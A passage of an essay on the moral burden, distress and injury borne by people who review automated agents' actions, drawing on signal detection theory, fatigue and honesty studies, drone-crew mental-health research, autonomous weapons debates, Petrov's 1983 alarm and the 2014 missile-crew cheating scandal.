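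Load and burden also last different lengths of time. Load ends when the task does, although the tiredness may take a night's sleep to pass. Burden can begin before the shift, when the reviewer thinks about what might go wrong, and continue long after it. A command the reviewer approved in January may leak a password in March, and the reviewer may still be thinking about it the following year.

An employer has good reason to reduce any load that doesn't help the reviewer judge the command. It shouldn't try to remove all felt burden, because the easiest way for a reviewer to feel none is to stop caring what happens to the customers. The employer should instead aim for people to feel about as responsible as they are, which would mean less felt responsibility for the train driver and more for the reviewer who approves commands unread.

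### The objection that burden is only worry

Someone could accept that moral burden differs from cognitive load and still think the distinction has no practical use. A reviewer who dreads wiping a database keeps thinking about it, which takes up working memory they need to check the script. Psychologists who study anxiety have long proposed that worry impairs performance in this way. If burden affects people only through worry, an employer can treat it as one more source of load.

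The objection is partly right, because worrying is a mental activity and competes with others. But burden also gives people a reason to act differently, whether or not they are worried. A reviewer who knows the database is live should refuse a command on weaker evidence than one working in a test environment.

Signal detection theory can quantify this. If a watcher has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.68, as in the earlier example, and one action in 2,000 is bad, the cut-off that minimises expected harm is d′/2 + ln(β)/d′ standard deviations above the average harmless case. Here β is the odds that an action is harmless (1,999 to 1) divided by the number of false alarms that would do as much harm as one miss.

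In a test environment, a miss might be as bad as ten false alarms. The best cut-off is then about 3.32, and the watcher should catch 26% of bad actions and stop one harmless action in about 2,200. If the watcher's sensitivity and the difficulty of the commands stay the same, but the database is live and a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best cut-off falls to about 1.60. The watcher should then catch 86% of bad actions and stop 5.5% of harmless ones, or about 22 in a shift of 400.

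Worry that takes up working memory should lower d′ instead. To separate these effects, researchers could have three groups review the same commands. The first group would believe the commands were simulated, the second would believe they were live, and the third would believe they were simulated but memorise dot patterns while reviewing them. If burden works only by taking up memory, some amount of memorising should make the third group perform like the second. If no amount does, and the second group stops more commands with the same d′, the objection fails.

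### Cadets with four seconds to decide

An experiment at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels comes closer to supervisory work, although it measured felt responsibility rather than worry. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers play drone operators who decided whether to attack a group of enemies. In some scenarios, the right answer was obvious. In the "moral" scenarios, attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, and an AI system advised them in some blocks. After seeing the outcome, they rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

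| | Average felt responsibility |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds to decide | 73.26 |
| 4 seconds to decide | 70.82 |
| Without AI advice | 75.22 |
| With AI advice | 69.11 |

In the experiment, people reported feeling slightly less responsible when they had less time. If moral burden were the same as cognitive load, they should have felt more of it. However, the experiment didn't measure stress, and people can feel less responsible for a decision but more stressed by it.

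The differences are statistically significant but small, at about 2 and 6 points on a 200-point scale. The drop under time pressure may also be reasonable, since a person with only four seconds to weigh civilian lives has less opportunity to get the decision right. The drop with AI advice is harder to justify, because the participant still made the final choice.

The averages were also oddly high, at around 70, given that everyone knew no real person could be hurt. The participants may have been rating how far the choice was theirs rather than how heavily it weighed on them. If so, the scale would miss much of the difference between a game and a live attack.

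Salatino and colleagues expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI system and so change their decisions. The scenario is the only factor they report as affecting attack rates. Cadets attacked in 96% of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 60% of the moral cases and 2% of the cases where it was clearly wrong. These averages could hide some reliance on the AI system, because the effects of advice to attack and advice to hold back could cancel out. But the experiment gives no sign that time pressure made cadets more or less willing to attack.

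### Moral judgement after a tiring task

In *Moral fatigue* (2019), Timmons and Byrne tested whether mental tiredness changes moral judgements. They gave some participants a tiring task, then asked about cases such as killing one person to save five. In the first experiment, with 196 people, tired participants judged the killing less permissible than rested ones did, but only when the question focused on killing the one person rather than saving the others. In the second experiment, with 187 people, tiredness also changed judgements of good actions, such as jumping onto railway tracks to rescue someone.

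Timmons (2018), in the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Processes in Moral Judgement*, tired participants by having them write an essay without using any word that contained the letters "a" or "n". The tired participants felt worse about their moral judgements than rested participants did, even when the two groups judged similarly. Timmons concludes that controlling one's emotions after a moral judgement takes effort.

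This finding on emotions may be more relevant to supervisors than the one on permissibility. It suggests that load can increase distress after a decision without changing the decision or its stakes. A reviewer may therefore feel worse about a risk taken at the end of a hard day than about the same risk taken on an easier day. The experiments used imaginary cases, though, so they can't show how long the feeling would last after a real one.

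Timmons and Byrne's result on permissibility fits an influential theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, which holds that refusing to harm one person is quick and intuitive, while weighing the number of lives takes effort. Anything that leaves less room for effortful thought should therefore make people less willing to sacrifice one person to save many. Rehren combined 68 studies of such dilemmas, with 14,003 participants, including both of Timmons and Byrne's experiments. The studies used memory tasks, earlier exertion, time limits or instructions to think carefully.

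The average effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but tiny (g = 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). Hedges' g is close to Cohen's d, so the average is as small as the effect in the large 2021 test of ego depletion. It may also be too high, because Rehren found few small studies with results against the theory, which suggests that some went unpublished. A standard correction for this moved the average to −0.02. Studies that tired people beforehand had a larger average effect than those that loaded their memory, but that average was not statistically distinguishable from zero either.

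*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, one of the larger studies in the set, had 543 people answer under time pressure and 559 after a delay. The time-pressure group accepted the sacrifice in 48.6% of the dilemmas and the delay group in 45.3%. The difference is not significant, and it is in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts.

The evidence on physical exhaustion is no clearer. In *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard* (Weippert, Rickler and colleagues, 2018), 32 male football fans considered moral dilemmas while riding exercise bikes. Those who pedalled close to their limit tended to be less willing to sacrifice one person than those who pedalled at a moderate pace, but only when the harm was indirect. The researchers counted marginal results as trends, and each group had only 16 men.

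Stress has conflicting effects as well. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* describes a common finding that people under more stress are less willing to sacrifice one person to save many. But it also describes a study in which people more tired of COVID-19 information were more willing to do so in dilemmas about the pandemic. These results can't settle whether burden works through worry. Loading people's memory barely changes their answers to such dilemmas, so similar answers from burdened and unburdened people wouldn't show that both groups had equal mental capacity to spare.

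The dilemmas most relevant to a supervisor are those in which someone else is about to act. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, participants decided in some cases whether to sacrifice one person themselves, and in others whether to stop someone else from doing it. They accepted the sacrifice 64% of the time when they had to carry it out and 73% of the time when they only had to let it happen. Cognitive load made no overall difference, but its effect depended on the participant's role. Reviewing an agent's action combines parts of both roles, because the agent has chosen the action but can't take it until the reviewer approves.

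### Honesty in the morning, afternoon and night

What people think is right may differ from what they do when they could gain by cheating. *The Morning Morality Effect* (Kouchaki and Smith, 2014) reported that people cheat more in the afternoon. In each of its first two experiments, 62 students saw a square of dots and said which side had more. They earned ten times as much for answering "right" as for "left", whether or not the answer was correct. Afternoon participants gave false answers more often, but all participants had chosen their own time slots, so the morning and afternoon groups may have differed in other ways.

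Kouchaki and Smith fixed this in two later experiments by assigning people at random. In one, 102 people could lie to a partner to earn an extra 25 cents, and 65% lied in the afternoon compared with 43% in the morning, a difference of about 11 people. In the other, which had 48 participants, the afternoon group claimed to have solved an average of 4.5 out of ten unsolvable puzzles, compared with 2.6 for the morning group.

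Their explanation is that ego depletion builds up during the day through ordinary acts such as choosing breakfast and watching one's words. To measure this, they asked participants whether they would rather read *People* magazine or *The New York Review of Books*, and counted *People* as a sign of depleted self-control. More participants chose it in the afternoon (59%, compared with 41%), but the difference wasn't significant.

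This explanation is doubtful because large replications found almost no depletion effect. Larger samples also don't show that people are less honest in the afternoon, whatever the cause. In a 2021 conference poster, *No effect of time of day on dishonest behavior*, Jiang, Gong and colleagues combined 32 samples with 6,792 people and found no significant effect (g = 0.056). In their own experiments, 315 students cheated more in the afternoon, while 559 male criminals seemed to cheat more in the morning, although the criminals' result fell just short of significance.

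Brian Gunia and others later found that early risers behaved better in the morning and night owls behaved better in the evening. This also counts against depletion, which should make both groups behave worse as the day goes on. The finding fits better with the idea that people behave worse when their body clock makes them sleepy.

Dickinson (2026), in *Nighttime Ethics*, tested that idea by having 105 young adults make the same choices twice, once between 3 and 5 in the afternoon and once between 3 and 5 in the morning. On a nine-point scale where 9 means fighting sleep, they averaged 4.02 by day and 7.39 at night. They did three tasks for real money:

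- **Die roll.** They imagined rolling a die and reported the number. A report of 1 to 5 paid that many dollars, and a 6 paid nothing. Lying cost no other participant anything.
- **Coin flips.** They flipped a coin ten times and reported the heads. Each head paid $1, which came out of another participant's earnings.
- **Trolley.** They decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' payments. Their own money was not at risk.

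At night, more people reported the die roll that paid the full $5. Sleepiness did not significantly change the coin flip reports or the trolley choices. People did cheat each other on the coin flips, but they reported an average of 5.56 heads by day and 5.33 at night, so if anything they cheated slightly less when sleepy. Dickinson takes this as evidence that moral choices that affect other people are stable under this kind of fatigue.

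The increase in dishonesty on the die roll may be due to chance. Dickinson had planned to compare average payoffs, which didn't differ significantly. The rate of $5 reports was an exploratory measure and the only one of seven outcomes with a significant night effect. The finding that people didn't become more willing to hurt each other is more useful, although a sample this size could easily miss a small effect.

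Time pressure might also lead people to cheat. Two experiments in 2012, with 72 people each, found that it did. *Does Honesty Require Time?* repeated one of them with 428 people and an important change to the procedure, and found no increase in cheating. In *Too Tired to be Honest*, Bialas, Boksem and colleagues (2025) announced a preregistered experiment on mental fatigue and dishonesty.

On this evidence, employers have little reason to fear that fatigue or time pressure will make reviewers less ethical as the day goes on. But cheating for a few dollars is a poor model of what goes wrong in a review. Reviewers are tempted to save the effort of reading, which may not feel like a moral choice, so someone who would never take a stranger's money might still approve a script without opening it.

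### What a single session leaves out

Participants in these experiments made their choices in a session or two. The conscientious reviewer wrongly approves about 11 bad actions a year, or about 55 in five years, and some of them come to light months later. Memories of the customers whose records disappeared might add up until the next mistake feels unbearable, or the reviewer might get used to them. A one-hour experiment can't show which is more likely because its participants haven't lived through five years of such mistakes. Researchers also can't ethically cause the deaths or ruined lives that may lead to moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that some people feel after serious wrongdoing.

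A survey of experienced reviewers could also mislead because those who felt the most burden may have quit. Suppose a company hires 100 reviewers. Half rate their burden at 80 out of 100 and half at 40, so the average is 60. Over five years, 30 of the heavily burdened reviewers quit, and nobody who stays feels any different. The average among the remaining 70 is about 51. A manager who compares the two surveys might conclude that people get used to the responsibility, but the average fell only because heavily burdened reviewers left.

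## Moral distress and moral injury in people who work at a distance

Reviewers who quit because the work weighs on them can have different problems. One may be angry because her manager kept overruling her objections, which is moral distress. Another may be unable to forgive himself for approving a command that exposed patients' medical records. If his guilt lasts, it may be a moral injury.

The philosopher Andrew Jameton introduced the term "moral distress" in a 1984 book on nursing ethics. He meant the strain people feel when they believe they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it nearly impossible to do it. For example, an intensive-care nurse may feel this strain when doctors decide to continue a treatment and the nurse has to give it despite believing, rightly or wrongly, that it will only prolong the patient's suffering.

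Some of this feeling can remain after the patient has died or gone home. Nursing scholars call what remains moral residue. In 2009, Elizabeth Epstein and Ann Hamric proposed that it builds up, so that each new episode starts from a higher level of distress than the one before and the peaks rise over the years. They call this the crescendo effect.

Whether the peaks keep rising depends on whether the residue fades. Suppose each episode adds 10 points of distress and leaves 3 of them permanently. The tenth episode then starts at 27 and peaks at 37. If instead 30% of the distress at each peak remains when the next episode begins, the peaks level off at about 14. Both patterns start with a peak of 10 and a residue of 3, so researchers would have to follow the same people through several episodes to tell the patterns apart.

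### Two versions of moral injury

According to *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025), the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" after treating Vietnam veterans. Shay defines it as a betrayal of what is right, by someone with legitimate authority, when the stakes are high. Brett Litz and colleagues (2009) gave more weight to the person's own conduct. They define it as resulting from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about something that violates one's deeply held moral beliefs.

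Suppose a manager tells a reviewer that a database is a test copy, and the reviewer approves its deletion without reading the command. The database turns out to hold real patients' records. This fits Shay's definition of moral injury if the manager lied, and Litz's if the reviewer now believes that approving the command unread was seriously wrong. Litz's definition covers more people who work at a distance, because someone can fail to prevent an act, or learn about it, without being there.

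Both definitions describe what happened to a person, but researchers also use "moral injury" for the lasting guilt, shame or loss of trust that may follow. Two people can go through the same event, and only one may still suffer from it years later. Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues note in *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* that some researchers want the term to refer to a type of event, not its consequences. A survey can therefore report widespread "moral injury" without showing how many people are unwell.

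| | What brings it on | Typical signs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral distress | Believing one knows the right action and being unable to take it | Frustration, anger, a sense of powerlessness |
| Moral injury | A serious wrong that one did, failed to prevent or witnessed, or a betrayal by someone in authority | Lasting guilt, shame, loss of trust |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Exposure to death, serious injury or sexual violence, or the threat of them | Intrusive memories, avoidance, being easily startled |
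| Burnout | Prolonged strain at work | Exhaustion, cynicism, doubts about one's own effectiveness |

Shay thought PTSD described habits that keep people alive in mortal danger and persist after it has passed. A drone operator who has never been in danger can still be ashamed of a strike. However, the diagnosis doesn't require personal danger. Since 2013, the standard American manual of mental disorders has also counted traumatic material that people see on a screen, but only if they see it for work.

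PTSD and moral injury are hard to separate in practice because both can involve guilt, shame and loss of trust. *Eye in the sky*, Wallace and Costello's 2017 review of research on drone operators, cites an earlier report that researchers had yet to validate moral injury as a distinct condition. It is still not a diagnosis. *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*, by the Special Operations Association of America, says that the diagnostic manual now lists it among the problems that may need clinical attention, a category that also includes homelessness.

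### Post-traumatic stress in drone crews

Drone crews are the best-studied people who do harm from a distance, but most of the studies measured PTSD. Wallace and Costello found that between 2% and 5% of operators had clinically significant symptoms. That is low compared with the 4% to 17% other researchers have reported for American veterans of the Iraq War, and close to the 3.5% of American civilian adults who have PTSD in a given year.

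| Group studied | How researchers identified PTSD | Drone or intelligence personnel | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone operators, 2010 survey | Anonymous questionnaire | 5% | 2% of non-combatant airmen |
| Air Force drone operators, published 2014 | Questionnaire | 4.3% | None reported |
| Air Force intelligence operators, published 2015 | Anonymous questionnaire | 2.5% | 2% of other staff in the same units |
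| Army drone operators, 2012 to 2014 | Diagnoses in medical records | 3.26% | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

The 4.3% comes from a survey of roughly 1,000 operators by Chappelle and colleagues. They counted anyone who scored at least 37 on a scale from 17 to 85. The usual cut-off for a diagnosis is 50, so fewer than 4.3% would have met it. Wallace and Costello defend the lower cut-off because milder symptoms can develop into PTSD.

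Medical records probably undercount symptoms. Wallace and Costello cite evidence that military personnel are two to four times more likely to report symptoms in an anonymous survey than in a screening that identifies them. Drone operators have a particular reason not to report them. Tanner Yackley, a former sensor operator on the MQ-9 Reaper, told the Special Operations Association of America that taking a common type of antidepressant puts an operator on non-flying status.

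*Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers, including 2,856 drone operators, for an average of two and a half years. The operators were younger than other soldiers, had served for less time and had higher aptitude scores. After adjustment for these and other differences, they were 34% less likely than the others to receive a new diagnosis of PTSD (95% confidence interval 20% to 46%).

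Nelson and colleagues describe their finding as reassuring, and it does count against the idea that PTSD is unusually common among Army drone operators. But the comparison group included infantry soldiers, whose work is more dangerous. The data didn't record what anyone had seen or done, so operators who had watched dozens of strikes were grouped with those who had watched none. Operators were also 35% less likely to take a screening questionnaire, though those who did scored about the same as other soldiers. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that operators may play down their symptoms to keep working.

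Reviews of this research disagree. *Cry in the sky* (2021) concludes that drone operators and their support staff are more likely to suffer from PTSD, exhaustion and burnout. Norrholm and colleagues also conclude that these workers have more psychiatric symptoms in general than the crews of conventional aircraft, but they describe a large Air Force study, covering 2003 to 2019, in which both drone and conventional pilots had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs. Nelson and colleagues report that a systematic review by Armour and Ross (2017) called for more research on drone operators' health.

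Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Drone operators can look worse off than airmen who never see combat and better off than soldiers on the ground.

### Overwork, and what crews see and do

Burnout in drone crews seems to come mostly from their working conditions. In the first Air Force survey that Wallace and Costello describe, operators of unarmed surveillance drones reported more job stress, exhaustion and cynicism than operators of armed drones. If killing were the main cause of burnout, the armed group should have been worse off. In later surveys, the biggest sources of stress were staff shortages, rotating shifts, extra administrative duties and long hours. Yackley says that when an important mission needed experienced people, commanders could keep an operator working after a shift of eight to twelve hours.

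Post-traumatic symptoms appear to depend more on what crews see and do. Norrholm and colleagues report a 2019 study by Chappelle's team in which operators who had witnessed bystanders' deaths, or felt partly responsible for them, were more likely to have symptoms of PTSD. But in the 2014 survey, people with longer hours and longer postings were also more likely to have these symptoms. Long hours may make it harder to recover, or they may give operators more chances to see someone die. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare operators who worked the same hours but saw different things.

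It is also unclear whether firing the weapon is worse than watching. Norrholm and colleagues cite a book by Phelps on 254 Air Force personnel, in which those who released weapons reported the most psychological trauma. They give figures of 73% for that group and 11% each for people who assisted and people who watched. These appear to be shares of the whole sample, so if most of the sample had released weapons, that group would have the largest share even if its members were at no greater risk. A 2022 study they also cite divided crew members into a distressed group and a healthy one. Pilots who carried out strikes were more common in the distressed group, but so were image analysts, who don't fire weapons. Sensor operators, who guide the missile to its target, were more common in the healthy group.

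Norrholm and colleagues describe a patient they call Jane, who investigated safety problems with drones for the Air Force. She watched recordings of collisions and unintended deaths over and over to find out what had gone wrong. She hadn't killed anyone and couldn't have stopped the deaths. After three years she became irritable and withdrawn, and later she had nightmares in which she was present at the events. A structured interview confirmed PTSD, although she had told her therapist that she couldn't have it because she had "just watched videos." Her job resembles that of a reviewer who investigates failures after they happen. A single case can't show how often such work causes harm, but it shows that someone can be badly affected by watching recordings of past events.

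Some of what crews go through is closer to moral distress. They may watch enemy fire pin down soldiers on their own side but lack permission to shoot. If they believe shooting would be right, their situation is like that of Jameton's nurse. A crew that has run out of missiles may feel just as awful, but nobody is preventing it from doing what it thinks is right.

The most direct evidence on moral injury comes from Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (RPA means remotely piloted aircraft). They surveyed about 380 people on how often they had experienced 16 kinds of combat event remotely, and how much support they got from colleagues and leaders. They measured moral injury with the Moral Injury Events Scale, nine questions about witnessing wrongs, committing them and being betrayed.

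Combat exposure was about twice as strongly related to moral injury as support was. Events that involved non-combatants or made people feel responsible were most strongly related to moral injury, especially to the questions about witnessing wrongs. Support from leaders was mainly related to the questions about betrayal.

The strength of these links is hard to interpret because the scale's questions are about events. Someone who has watched a missile kill a child will probably agree that they have seen something morally wrong, whether or not it still troubles them. The link between exposure and "moral injury" may therefore arise partly because people are reporting the same event twice. Colon Rivera and colleagues give no rate of lasting moral injury, and they point out that the people with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave.

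They also tested whether support weakens the link between combat events and moral injury, using 128 combinations of event, source of support and outcome. About 6 would be expected to be significant by chance, and they found two to three times the chance rate, or roughly 13 to 19. Because the combinations overlap, a chance result in one can also appear in others, so this excess is weaker evidence than it looks. Support also didn't always have the expected protective effect.

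Content moderators would make a useful civilian comparison for drone crews, because they too may watch violence for whole shifts but don't choose targets or help to kill anyone. If both groups felt equally guilty after seeing equally terrible things, watching would be enough to explain the guilt, but if drone crews felt much guiltier, their part in the killing would be the more likely cause. Intensive-care nurses often carry out decisions that someone else has made, so comparing nurses who agreed with a decision with those who didn't could separate moral distress from the strain of watching patients die.

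### The study Congress ordered

The US defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of people who work with combat drones. According to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025), the study must estimate how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among both the people who fly the aircraft and those who analyse the images. It must also compare them with conventional combat aircrew and with people in non-flying combat roles.

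The president signed the act on 18 December 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025), and the Pentagon has a year from then to report to Congress. The report must be unclassified (Task & Purpose, *Congress wants to screen drone operators for PTSD, depression*). The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published any results yet.

The study could settle some of the disagreements about comparison groups. Estimating how common moral injury is will be harder, since there is no agreed diagnosis and the researchers will have to choose their own threshold. They would also need to record each person's shift work, lost sleep, isolation and exposure to civilian deaths to show which of these cause harm. Army Times (2026) quotes Seth Norrholm, lead author on the 2023 review, as saying that the military is receptive to data showing how to improve operators' readiness.

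An expert told DefenseScoop that the study will probably cover long-range drones like those the US used in Iraq and Afghanistan. The study may therefore reveal little about the small, short-range drones common in Ukraine, and even less about weapons that select their own targets.

### Whether autonomous weapons would spare their operators

The US Defense Department defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre suggests that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if such weapons did the killing. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar make a similar argument and conclude that replacing soldiers with these weapons is an ethical imperative. As Alexander describes it, their argument is roughly this:

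1. Many soldiers suffer moral injury because they kill or help to kill.
2. Autonomous weapons would do some of this killing in their place.
3. People don't feel responsible for killings that a machine decides on.
4. So fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury.

Alexander objects that the third step is an assumption. Scharre himself doesn't necessarily favour using the weapons, and he worries about what kind of people we would be if we handed the moral burden of war to machines. Alexander replies that operators may go on bearing it:

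1. Soldiers feel responsible for what they do with a weapon, and commanders feel responsible for what their troops do.
2. Soldiers become attached to robots and may treat them as team-mates or as extensions of themselves.
3. People can feel guilty about harm that was outside their control.
4. So some operators will feel responsible for an autonomous weapon's killings, and some may suffer moral injury, especially if it breaks the laws of war.

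To support the first step, Alexander draws on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool act together as a single unit. Alexander's example is a Marine with a rifle, who can't control the bullet once he has fired it but still feels responsible for where it lands. However, the Marine chose whom to shoot at, and the operator of an autonomous weapon may not have. A commander is a better comparison, because troops make their own choices and the commander still has to answer for them.

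The evidence for the second step is weaker than it looks. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, and some held funeral-like rituals when a robot was destroyed. But soldiers can mourn a comrade without feeling guilty about what he did. Alexander also quotes research by Groom and colleagues that partly counts against him. They write that people may feel that a robot they control remotely is part of themselves, but respond to an autonomous robot much as they would to another person. If so, operators of today's drones should identify more closely with their machines than operators of fully autonomous ones.

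Alexander's third step is the most convincing. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. We would tell the driver that he isn't to blame, but we would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Alexander argues that the owner of a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian would probably feel something similar. That seems plausible, and it casts doubt on the claim that people never feel responsible for a machine's decisions, but it doesn't show that the feeling would last for years or amount to an injury.

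Nobody has direct evidence on operators of fully autonomous weapons. Alexander says that the only data on new military technology and moral distress come from drone crews, who still make the decision to fire. The Brussels cadets who had AI advice felt slightly less responsible, which is the direction Scharre's argument predicts, but they kept the final choice and gave their ratings straight after each decision. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who thinks that people who kill from a distance may feel detached at the time and reconsider what they did long afterwards.

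Galliott also suggests that autonomy could create a new risk of moral injury if a system prevents operators from overseeing an attack in line with their values. An operator who sees that the weapon has targeted the wrong house but can't stop it would be in much the same position as the nurse who has to continue a treatment.

Even if autonomous weapons made each strike easier on their operators, the total number of moral injuries could rise if armies carried out more strikes. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 strikes involve three people each, and that each person has a 2% chance of a moral injury per strike. About 60 injuries would result. With one supervisor per strike and a 1% chance, there would be about 10. But if the weapons made strikes so cheap that an army carried out 10,000 of them, there would be about 100. These figures leave out the people the strikes kill. Anyone who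 argues that autonomous weapons would spare operators moral injury therefore needs to estimate how often armies would use them, as well as how each strike would affect the operators.

### One failure after years without harm

A drone crew may see people die many times in a career, whereas a reviewer who checks 400 actions a shift may go years without seeing serious harm, because most of the bad commands that get through do repairable damage. Suppose one action in 200,000 would ruin people's lives and the reviewer catches three-quarters of these. Over five years and 440,000 actions, the reviewer would have about a 42% chance of missing at least one. Such a miss is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, though colleagues may well blame whoever clicked "approve".

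The reviewer's reaction afterwards may depend on how the miss happened. A reviewer who read the command properly and had no reason to suspect it is in a similar position to Williams's truck driver, and regret makes sense even though there is nothing to forgive. A reviewer who approved it unread is at fault, and Litz's version of moral injury fits if the reviewer sees this as a serious wrong. If managers had ignored repeated warnings that nobody could read long scripts in 72 seconds, the reviewer may feel betrayed, as in Shay's version.

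The reviewer may not know which of these happened. Few people could remember one approval among the 2,000 they gave that week, and once the damage is known, the command may look obviously dangerous. A record of what was on the screen, and for how long, could relieve a careful reviewer of unwarranted guilt, but it could also confirm a careless reviewer's fear of having been at fault.

Much of what seems to make drone work painful is missing from the reviewer's job. Drone crews may watch a man play with his children for weeks before they kill him, and then stay to count the bodies. The reviewer may see only the number of lost records in a log, and may never learn whose they were. The crescendo effect doesn't fit a single failure either, unless earlier episodes, such as objections a manager overruled, have already left some moral residue.

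The quiet years could make the failure easier or harder to bear. A reviewer who has stopped seeing the outcomes as their concern might feel little, while one who took pride in a clean record and never had to live with a smaller mistake might be devastated. The drone studies can't show which is more likely, because their subjects see harm much more often. Train drivers are a closer comparison, since they can work for years before a first fatal accident, but they usually see the person they hit.

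## What moral endurance is and how automation weakens felt responsibility

Under the working definition, moral endurance means coping well, continuing to care about the outcomes and being ready to step in. Coping alone isn't enough, because a reviewer who no longer cares what happens to the customers would probably get over a serious failure sooner than one who does. Moral endurance requires at least four things, and a person can have some of them without the others.

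The reviewer has to attend to what could harm other people. This is narrower than vigilance, because someone can spot every untidy line in a script without checking which database it deletes. The reviewer also has to feel responsible for the result and be ready to object even when the queue is moving and the last thousand commands were harmless. Someone who sees a problem and cares about it may still click "approve" because colleagues are waiting.

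After an error, the reviewer has to recover, which means going back to checking as carefully as the stakes warrant. Someone who let a destructive command through might instead refuse everything for a week, or stop reading because reading didn't help. Reviewers also have to recover from groundless objections, which are far more common than misses. The conscientious reviewer in the earlier example raises 880 groundless objections a year and has only 11 misses, so embarrassment could change how they work on many more occasions than guilt could.

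### Resilience, courage, conscientiousness and numbness

Psychologists generally use "resilience" to mean adapting well to hardship, which overlaps with recovery. But a reviewer can recover from a mistake by deciding that someone else is responsible for customers' records, and they would appear resilient on a questionnaire about mood and sleep.

Courage means acting despite danger or serious consequences. A reviewer may need it to defy a manager who wants a release out by five. On most days, though, nothing is frightening, and the difficulty is reading the 300th command carefully when it looks like the 299th. A soldier who would run into gunfire for a friend might still approve that command without reading it.

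Conscientiousness, the personality trait of being organised, hard-working and dutiful, should help, but its effect depends largely on what the person thinks their duty is. If the employer counts reviews per hour, a conscientious reviewer may take pride in finishing 400 every day, and may read less of each one to do so.

Emotional numbness is the state easiest to mistake for moral endurance, because a numb operator stays calm, rarely complains and can last for years in the job. An employer can tell the two apart only by what the operator does when there is reason to object.

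### Three operators

An operator who is never troubled may still be doing the job well, since people can care about outcomes without agonising over them. Never stopping an action is stronger evidence of a problem. The conscientious reviewer stops about four actions a shift, so only about one shift in 65 should pass without a stop. Even the watcher in a test environment, who rightly tolerates many more misses, would stop about 50 actions a year. A year without any stops suggests that the operator isn't judging the actions at all.

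An operator can lie awake worrying about a system and still miss the failure they feared. The worry shows that the operator cares about the outcome, but not that they were paying attention, and it may have used up some of the attention they needed. One miss doesn't show a lack of moral endurance either. An employer would have to look at how the operator handles many actions before drawing any conclusion.

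A supervisor who sees a fault but has no authority to stop the system, or sees it only two seconds before the harm, may still have great moral endurance, because a person can have a capacity without the chance to use it. They may suffer moral distress, and whoever designed the job may owe them an apology. But if they had time to warn someone with the authority to stop the system and kept quiet, their readiness to object is in doubt.

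### Petrov's alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

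Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure the alarm was false. He also said that no rule limited how long he could think before reporting, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders. After the incident, his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep up the log.

He clearly felt responsible and was ready to contradict the machine. But part of his success came from sound reasoning about base rates, which is a skill rather than a moral quality. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given night was one in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm was one in 1,000. An alarm would then be false about 99 times in 100, before considering how many missiles it showed.

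Petrov's case also differs from the reviewer's because he had to doubt an alarm while a siren held his full attention, whereas the reviewer has to doubt a system that reports nothing wrong on an ordinary afternoon. Good judgement on one night can't show how well someone would hold up over years of such work. No one can know what a different report from Petrov would have led to, either, because the decision to retaliate belonged to people above him.

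### The missile crews

American missile crews are a closer example of the long, uneventful watch. Two officers sit underground for 24 hours at a time, in charge of nuclear missiles, and wait for a launch order that has never come. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that investigators looking into illegal drug use had found that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared the answers to monthly proficiency tests. The Air Force eventually implicated about 90 launch officers, close to half of those at the base, some for knowing about the cheating without reporting it.

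Deborah Lee James, then the Air Force secretary, attributed the cheating to pressure for perfect scores. Officers needed 90% to pass, and most could have managed that honestly, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, so officers felt they had to get 100%. Morale was also poor. In 2013 the Associated Press had reported on an unpublished study by the research organisation RAND that found signs of burnout among launch officers. But if James was right, the cheating doesn't show that years of waiting had worn away the crews' sense of responsibility.

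If she was right, the officers had come to feel answerable for the score instead of the readiness it was meant to measure. The same could happen to reviewers whose bonuses depend on a monthly test with planted errors. The scandal is weaker evidence about attention or readiness to stop a system, because the crews weren't overseeing a machine that acted on its own, and nobody has shown that the officers who cheated were worse at the job.

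### Ten drone emergencies

Automation can weaken felt responsibility by leaving a person less to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues tested this in *Don't blame me* (2026) with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video something went wrong, such as a failing camera or bad weather, and a sound signalled the person to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

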